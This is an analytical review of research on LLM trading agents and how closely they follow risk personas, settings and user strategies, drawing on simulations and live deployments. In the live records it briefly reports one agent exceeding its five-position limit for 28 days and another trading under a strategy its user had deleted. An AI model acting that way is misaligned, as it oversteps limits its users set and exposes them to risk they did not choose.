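Loss aversion had the predicted effect in all four models at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. Herding had it only in Qwen, and relative performance only in GPT-4o-mini. Mispricing did not have it in any model.

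The two isolated successes, both with p-values of 0.04, are weak evidence. If there were no real effects, 16 independent tests would have a 56% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Even without the four loss aversion tests, the chance of two or more among the other 12 is about 12%. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0031, and 0.04 is far above this. Loss aversion meets the corrected threshold in three models and narrowly misses it in DeepSeek. The tests are not independent, since the same 32 agents supply all four results for a model, but this doesn't make the two values of 0.04 more convincing.

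The scores can detect the traits. Li and colleagues also ran simple programmed traders that followed rules from the financial literature, and these traders passed all four tests. When the researchers removed the traits from GPT-4o-mini's agents and sorted the agents into groups at random, no test was significant.

### Why staying is easier than switching

Loss aversion, the successful trait, is the only one whose predicted effect is to do nothing. Its strong version includes an instruction to "postpone major switches and decisions" after losses, which is close to a direct description of the behaviour the researchers measured. An agent can satisfy this instruction by staying where it is at every review, without working out whether the condition holds.

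An agent can appear loss-averse simply because it never switches. The loss-aversion score is an average over the reviews where the agent stayed. Each of these reviews scores the size of the fall in the agent's return from the previous ten days, or zero if the return did not fall. Suppose the return changes by −4, +2, −2 and +4 percentage points over four reviews. An agent that never switches scores (4 + 0 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1.5. An agent that switches after the first fall and then stays scores (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 0.67. The first agent appears more loss-averse, even though it stays whether its return rises or falls.

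The trait could raise the score without affecting the reviews. Its text also applies to agents' daily trades, where it tells them to hold on to losing shares or buy more of them. If this makes their returns swing more widely, their falls will be larger and their scores higher. The weak version of the trait tells agents to cut their losses decisively, so the test compares the strong version with an opposite instruction rather than with a neutral one.

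The other three traits predict a switch, and their scores use only the reviews at which the agent switched. A year has about 25 reviews. An agent that switches three times has a herding score based on three numbers and a loss-aversion score based on more than 20, so the herding score is much noisier. Half of the agents with a strong herding trait also had strong loss aversion, which discouraged them from switching.

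The review prompt also told every agent that its goal was to maximize profit, which probably interfered with both traits. This goal conflicts with herding, where an agent is supposed to follow the crowd on weaker evidence of profit. It overlaps with relative performance, because any agent that wants profit has a reason to move to the style that has been earning more. Agents with and without the relative performance trait may therefore behave alike. On 6 August 2024, one agent with both traits switched styles when 25 of the 32 agents were technical traders and the technical style was about $8,138 ahead. Its explanation mentioned both facts, so the case can't show which of them mattered.

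Mispricing was harder still for the agents to act on. The printed review prompt lists share prices, debts and cash flows but gives no estimate of what the shares are worth, though some agents' daily explanations mention a mispricing figure. The researchers scored mispricing partly by the return over the following 20 days, which no agent could know. A model could therefore have tried to act on this trait and still failed the test.

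The experiment gives good evidence that models respond to an instruction not to switch, but little evidence either way about the other three instructions. It therefore does not establish that models are unable to switch when a condition is met.

### Changing the role and changing the portfolio

Neither simulation includes a role that depends on momentum. The closest test is the second part of the fund experiment by Menon and colleagues, in which agents had to minimize emissions until a measured quantity passed a threshold, and then maximize profit. As with a momentum rule, the agents had to check the condition themselves and change their behavior when the result changed.

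The newer models consistently recognized when the goal had changed, and most then followed the new one with few lapses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B identified the right goal but often failed to pursue it fully. Failures were more common when a model took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had been running badly. After a first phase of 32 steps, most models spent new money on the right stocks but kept the stocks the previous manager had bought. Only GPT-5.1 consistently sold them within ten steps.

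The older models that Arike and colleagues tested also failed more by keeping the wrong stocks than by buying them, even though the prompt told them to sell. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini went from complying incompletely to complying consistently when they made explicit that the agent must use its whole budget, including shares it already owned.

For a trading agent with the InvestorBench rule, this makes existing holdings a more likely problem than forgetting the rule. Each day's prompt repeats the rule, so it is never far back in a long history. But if momentum turns negative and a fully invested agent takes caution to mean changing nothing, as the loss-averse agents did, it will keep all its risk. This mistake would explain why some InvestorBench agents had drawdowns that matched those from holding the stock.

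A slow response could also look like disobedience. On the earlier estimate, a role set by three-day momentum lasts less than four days on average. An agent that moves 20 percentage points of its portfolio a day needs four days to go from fully invested to 20% invested, so its role would often change back before it finished. The style-switching agents, which could switch only every ten days, would miss most of the role changes.

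FinPersona-Bench reminds its aggressive investor, "If the trend is up, BUY" and "If the trend breaks, SELL". These conditional instructions about momentum specify a trade, whereas the InvestorBench rule specifies an attitude to risk. With this reminder, Claude Sonnet 4.6 held large amounts of cash on some days, although its role was supposed to be bold. It probably sold when it saw a trend break. If so, the model followed a conditional instruction, and this may have been easier because the prompt specified the trade.

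## Records of deployed trading agents

Researchers wrote the agents' roles in the simulations. Deployed agents get their roles from users, whose other choices also affect the results. Trading costs also matter more in live markets, and many tests leave them out. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested trading agents' orders, and only 47 of them reported explicit transaction costs.

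In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two live systems, DX Terminal Pro and DXAP. They built both as members of DX Research Group, so they have an interest in the findings, though they report heavy losses and retract three of their own earlier results. DX Terminal Pro's trades are on a public blockchain, but outsiders can't check DXAP's raw logs.

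| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August |
| Agents | 3,505 funded accounts | 500 to 599 in all, 91 to 117 active at once |
| Money | Real ether, about 5,000 in total | Mostly paper accounts starting at $10,000 |
| Market | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Model | Qwen3-235B | Mostly Qwen3.7-Plus |
| Decisions | 7.5 million | 231,638 |
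| Fee per trade | 2.3% | 0.045% to 0.145% |

Ether is the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and memecoins are tokens based on jokes or internet culture. A perpetual future is a contract that tracks an asset's price and never expires. A paper account holds imaginary money and records what each order would have earned at live prices.

### Sliders and strategies

In DX Terminal Pro, users set an agent's character with five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification. They could also write strategies in their own words and give each one a priority and an expiry date. They could not normally choose individual trades.

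*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, April 2026) includes parts of the prompt used in DX Terminal Pro. When the risk slider is at 4 or 5, the software inserts a sentence telling the agent that "new launches and low-activity tokens are valid candidates." At 1 or 2, it inserts advice to prefer tokens with some track record. Software chooses the role, as in the code-based design for a momentum rule. Unlike the label "risk-averse," the inserted text also specifies which assets suit the role.

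The prompt had a category for conditional strategies, such as selling when a price drops by a given percentage. The agent had to classify each one as waiting, triggered, completed or blocked. These strategies resemble a momentum persona, except that they specify a trade instead of an attitude. Neither paper reports how often agents acted on them at the right moment.

### How closely agents followed their settings

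All five sliders in DX Terminal Pro changed the agents' behaviour in the intended direction. The share of decisions that led to a trade rose from 2.8% at the lowest activity setting to 16.8% at the highest. The amount spent rose from about 2% of the available ether at the lowest trade-size setting to about 95% at the highest.

In DXAP, the risk slider mainly affected leverage, which lets a trader hold a position larger than the money set aside for it. If an agent buys $5,000 of a future at 5 times leverage, it sets aside $1,000, called the margin. A 10% fall in the price costs the agent $500, or half the margin. When the fall approaches 20%, the margin is nearly gone and the exchange closes the position, which is called liquidation. The agent then gains nothing if the price recovers. At 10 times leverage, the margin for the same position is only $500, so liquidation comes at a fall of nearly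 10%.

Leverage rose by 0.425 per step of the risk slider, or 1.7 from the lowest setting to the highest. If an agent at the middle setting uses 5 times leverage, one at the lowest uses about 4.2 and one at the highest about 5.9. They would be liquidated after price falls of roughly 24% and 17%, respectively. The effect is real but moderate, and its tiny p-value (below 10⁻²⁷⁸) is due more to the thousands of trades than to a large difference between settings.

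Some users named a leverage in their strategy text, and agents asked for higher leverage generally used more. The rank correlation between requested and actual leverage was 0.836, where 1 would mean that the two were in exactly the same order. This doesn't establish that agents used the exact leverage requested, but it fits poorly with Barton and colleagues' conclusion that the software around the model determines behaviour more than anything in the strategy text.

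However, leverage is an incomplete measure of risk. DXAP keeps the margin for each position separate from the rest of the account. For a $5,000 position, moving from 5 to 10 times leverage brings liquidation closer but halves the most the agent can lose, from $1,000 to $500. The paper doesn't report how the risk setting affected position size, so it doesn't show whether a higher setting made agents risk more money.

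### When sliders and text conflict

Barton and colleagues report opposite outcomes in the two systems when the strategy text conflicted with the activity slider. In DX Terminal Pro, agents at the lowest slider setting traded on 3.95% of decisions if their text insisted on trading, compared with 1.51% otherwise. The researchers conclude that the slider overrode the text, because even the higher rate is low. But the text was associated with 2.6 times as much trading, so the slider seems to have limited the text's effect rather than overridden it. In DXAP, text that demanded frequent trading routinely led agents to trade far more often than the slider allowed.

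The two systems had different models, markets, schedules and tools, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the difference. DX Terminal Pro's prompt placed high-priority strategies above the sliders when those strategies called for an immediate or triggered action, so sliders didn't always outrank text. An agent with a cautious slider and a strategy of seeking risk after a rise could therefore behave differently in each system.

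The wording tests run before DX Terminal Pro launched are better evidence of cause. Using recorded situations, Barton and colleagues moved a sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The share of written explanations that cited the fee rose from 3% to 74%, with the same model, sentence and market. Similarly, when exceptions for high-priority strategies came after general pacing rules, the pacing rules still accounted for 68.6% of decisions not to trade. Earlier advice could outweigh a momentum rule near the end of a prompt in the same way.

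Agents also treated numerical limits as targets. When the researchers told agents at each activity level the minimum share of decisions on which they should not trade, those at the highest activity setting traded on 8.3% of decisions, less than the 10.7% at the middle setting. Replacing the numbers with comparative wording restored the intended order. Agents told they could "allocate up to 33%" likewise treated 33% as a target. A developer who replaces "risk-averse" with a number therefore also has to make clear whether it is a limit or a target, and should preferably enforce a limit in code.

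Agents can also keep following old instructions. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it still cited the strategy three weeks later. Barton and colleagues discuss this case as a memory problem. A momentum persona changes often, so an agent might retrieve notes it wrote in one role after switching to the other.

### Leverage and volatility

Barton and colleagues tested whether agents adapted to the market. For each of 6,400 closed DXAP positions, they measured the asset's volatility over the 24 hours before the agent entered. They then sorted the positions into six groups of nearly equal size.

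| Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Median leverage was 5.0 in every group, and the correlation between volatility and leverage was practically zero. Positions were slightly larger in more volatile assets (a rank correlation of 0.165), the opposite of what a cautious investor would normally do.

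The same leverage carries very different risks across these groups. If hourly returns are independent, the daily standard deviation is about 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.6% in the most volatile one. At 5 times leverage, a fall of about 20% triggers liquidation in both. A fall that large is more than 13 standard deviations in the calmest group but 2.3 in the most volatile.

Most agents did not reduce their leverage in volatile markets unprompted, which Barton and colleagues call the largest single defect in the DXAP record. However, the agents may have been following their instructions. A user who asks for 5 times leverage has not asked the agent to use less in a volatile market, and a slider set to 2 doesn't specify whether leverage or risk should stay constant. The finding doesn't show that agents would fail to make this adjustment if told to.

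Market conditions and an agent's own recent profits also affected sizing much less than its settings did. FinMem's rule is to be cautious after losses, which these agents apparently had no strong tendency to do. An experimenter who added such a rule would therefore have a fairly steady baseline for detecting any change.

However, the agents favored assets that had recently risen. They entered assets that had risen more than 0.75% in the past hour 2.46 times as often as would be expected from how frequently such rises occurred. Prices rose by an average of 1.37% in the four hours before entry and changed by an average of −0.07% in the four hours after, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some users had given their agents momentum strategies, which may explain part of the pattern.

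### Liquidations and users' choices

Of the 205 liquidations in the sample, 128 (62%) involved agents with a momentum style and the highest frequency setting. These agents held about 700 positions, or about 11% of the total, and about 18% of those positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of all the others. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions and had no liquidations, so a momentum style alone doesn't explain the high liquidation rate.

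Barton and colleagues conclude that users choose this risk when they set up an agent, but the pattern does not show that the frequency slider caused the liquidations. Someone who wants a fast momentum trader may also ask for high leverage, write a bolder strategy or prefer more volatile assets. A few people could also have produced much of the pattern. Barton and colleagues mention 19 DXAP users, six of whom traded real money. If those 19 created the whole fleet, they averaged more than 25 agents each. Assigning the frequency setting at random would separate its effect from the habits of the users who choose it.

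The evidence on stated risk has a similar weakness. One prompt change required the model to calculate and state its distance from liquidation before opening a position. In the example above, that distance would be a fall of nearly 20%. Agents complied in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of those without.

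Stating the distance probably didn't make the trades more dangerous. Barton and colleagues suggest that agents state it when they already intend an aggressive trade, which seems right. They also report that agents chose the same trade sizes whether or not they stated the distance, and conclude that calculation in the prompt cannot restrain an agent whose settings determine its leverage. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the agents that stated the distance may have been planning larger trades, which the calculation could have reduced to the ordinary size. The records also lack a placebo comparison, which FinPersona-Bench had for its reminders, though its results were mixed. It is safer to conclude that a correct figure in an agent's explanation does not show that the agent is restrained.

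In DX Terminal Pro, users who specified exit conditions or changes to settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform the market or pick winners. Selection by users may also explain some of this difference, because those who know to specify an exit may be better investors in other ways. Barton and colleagues describe the comparison as observational and don't claim that the wording caused the profits.

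### Which assets the agents saw

The September paper describes one result, about how assets were displayed, as cleanly causal. DXAP agents received a list of the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded assets. The fourth-biggest gainer was usually similar to the third but did not appear on the list of gainers. If the list had no influence, agents should have chosen the two at similar rates.

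The agents opened 290 positions in third-ranked gainers, the last on the list, and 160 in fourth-ranked ones. Barton and colleagues estimated the jump at this cut-off with a regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary boundary. Being on the list increased selection by a factor of 1.75 (95% interval 1.49 to 2.06). Nothing about the market changes sharply between third and fourth place, so users' preferences and market conditions are unlikely to explain the jump.

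Assets anywhere on the list made up 46.5% of entries, compared with 8.9% if agents had chosen at random. This larger gap is only a correlation, since the list also contains the assets that move and trade most. Still, the boundary result is a reason to expect that printing a momentum figure in a prompt will affect trading even without a persona rule attached to it.

### Herding

DX Terminal Pro also had real cases of the crowding that a shared momentum rule could cause. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts (45%) bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents did not communicate, but they received the same market data, and each purchase raised the volume and momentum that the others saw next. In the largest rush out of a token, 438 agents placed orders to sell POOPCOIN a median of 9.5 seconds apart. The researchers counted 3,878 episodes in which at least ten accounts sold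 the same token within ten minutes.

Although the agents had different sliders and strategies, their portfolios became more alike over the three weeks. The average overlap between two portfolios, measured as the share of their combined tokens that both held, rose from 30% to 47%. The agents shared a model and most of a prompt, but human traders herd too, and there was no comparison group with different models, so the record doesn't show how much of the herding came from the shared model.

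Barton and colleagues point out that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods in which agents both bought and sold the same token. This is weak evidence of balanced disagreement, because a period with a hundred purchases and one sale would also count.

### Losses and the choice of model

Neither group of agents did well. In DX Terminal Pro, the median account ended with 49% of its starting value, and 16% of accounts made a profit. Fees alone could have caused much of the loss. At 2.3% per trade, an account that moves all its money into a token and back 15 times loses half of it, even if prices never change.

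Fees explain less of the loss in DXAP. By 26 July, the agents had lost $217,000 at a standard fee of 0.055% per trade, and they would have lost $148,000 without fees. The paper-trading accounts also offered more favorable conditions than a real market, because they ignored the effect of an order on the price and the regular funding payments that holders of perpetual futures make or receive, and they liquidated positions later than the exchange would have.

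Over four days in August, DXAP agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of active agents and 53% of active retail accounts were in profit. Both periods are short, and the retail sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders. The agents did worse on both measures, but the comparison can't show whether a human given the same instructions would have done better.

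Switching to another model might not have helped. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded DXAP situations with three models, including Claude Fable 5 and Qwen3.7-Plus. They measured regret, the gap between the return of a model's choice and the best return achievable in that situation. Average regret was between 2.63% and 2.64% for all three models, and the differences were not statistically significant.

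When the researchers removed the option of staying out of the market and repeated 280 cases three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of them. The two Qwen models changed theirs in about 90% to 95%. All the models picked assets about as well as chance. Because the replay scored returns and not adherence, this tie is little evidence of which model follows instructions best. The unstable choices are more relevant here because they are another reason not to judge a persona's effect by a single order.

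### Other live records

In *When Agents Trade*, the agents traded in different styles over two months of live markets. The aggressive HedgeFundAgent kept betting on falling prices although the market was optimistic, so its aggression did not mean buying more when prices rose. It gained 39.7% on ether but lost heavily on Tesla and bitcoin. The agents also differed in design, so the results can't isolate the effect of a role.

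*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,627 positions held by four agents between February and August 2026. The agents came from the authors' own company, Hygentra, and about 18% of the positions involved real orders. The agents had fixed strategies based on momentum, reversals, breakouts and trends, and all had the same "normal" risk setting.

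Each position had a stop, a price at which the system would close it to limit the loss, and 97.5% of the total loss fell within these limits. But software carried out the stops, so this figure mostly measures the software, just as the risk gate in TradeArena can make any model appear to follow instructions. The agents' limit of five open positions is more informative. The reversal agent exceeded it for 28 days and held as many as seven, so nothing outside the model can have reliably enforced the limit. That agent was also the most profitable of the four.

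For three of the agents, the median stop was equally far from the entry price in calm and volatile markets. Naja and colleagues count this as discipline, whereas Barton and colleagues treat constant leverage as a defect. Which judgment fits depends on the mandate. A fixed 1% stop holds losses to the promised size, but ordinary price movements trigger it more often in a volatile market.

Naja and colleagues also conclude that the agents did not trade more after losing, because the share of trades that followed a loss matched each agent's overall rate of losing trades. For an agent that holds one position at a time, these two figures have to match almost exactly, since every trade but the last is followed by one other trade. The test can detect extra trading only when positions overlap, and it would miss an agent that traded again sooner after a loss.

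Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) used rules closer to a conditional persona in *LiveMACE*, a test that ran from 13 April to 13 May 2026. They gave five models paper-trading accounts in live cryptocurrency and stock markets, with a ranked list of rules from the system and a fictional client. One of the client's preferences was to keep 5% to 15% of the account in cash and to hold more only if the agent identified a "systemic market downturn." As with a momentum rule, the agent has to judge whether the condition holds, but the instruction sets a portfolio share rather than an attitude to risk.

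A program checked the agents' decisions against the binding rules, and pass rates ranged from 61% for Qwen3-Max to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Returns were again a poor guide to how well agents followed the rules: DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both earned about 5.7%, but their pass rates were 88% and 68%. Many breaches of the limit on holding a single asset came from errors in adding up existing holdings, new orders and price changes, not from overlooking the rule. The cash rule is a softer preference, and the main scores combine it with several others, so they don't show whether agents raised cash at the right time.

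Alpha Arena, a trading contest run by the laboratory nof1, came closer to giving the same model different risk instructions. According to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025), eight models each received $10,000 in each of four competitions. One, called Monk Mode, emphasized preserving capital, and another required high leverage on every trade. On the first day, Gemini 3 Pro's high-leverage account reached $11,743, while DeepSeek's fell by more than $1,000. Measuring obedience would require comparing each model's positions in Monk Mode with its positions in the ordinary competition.
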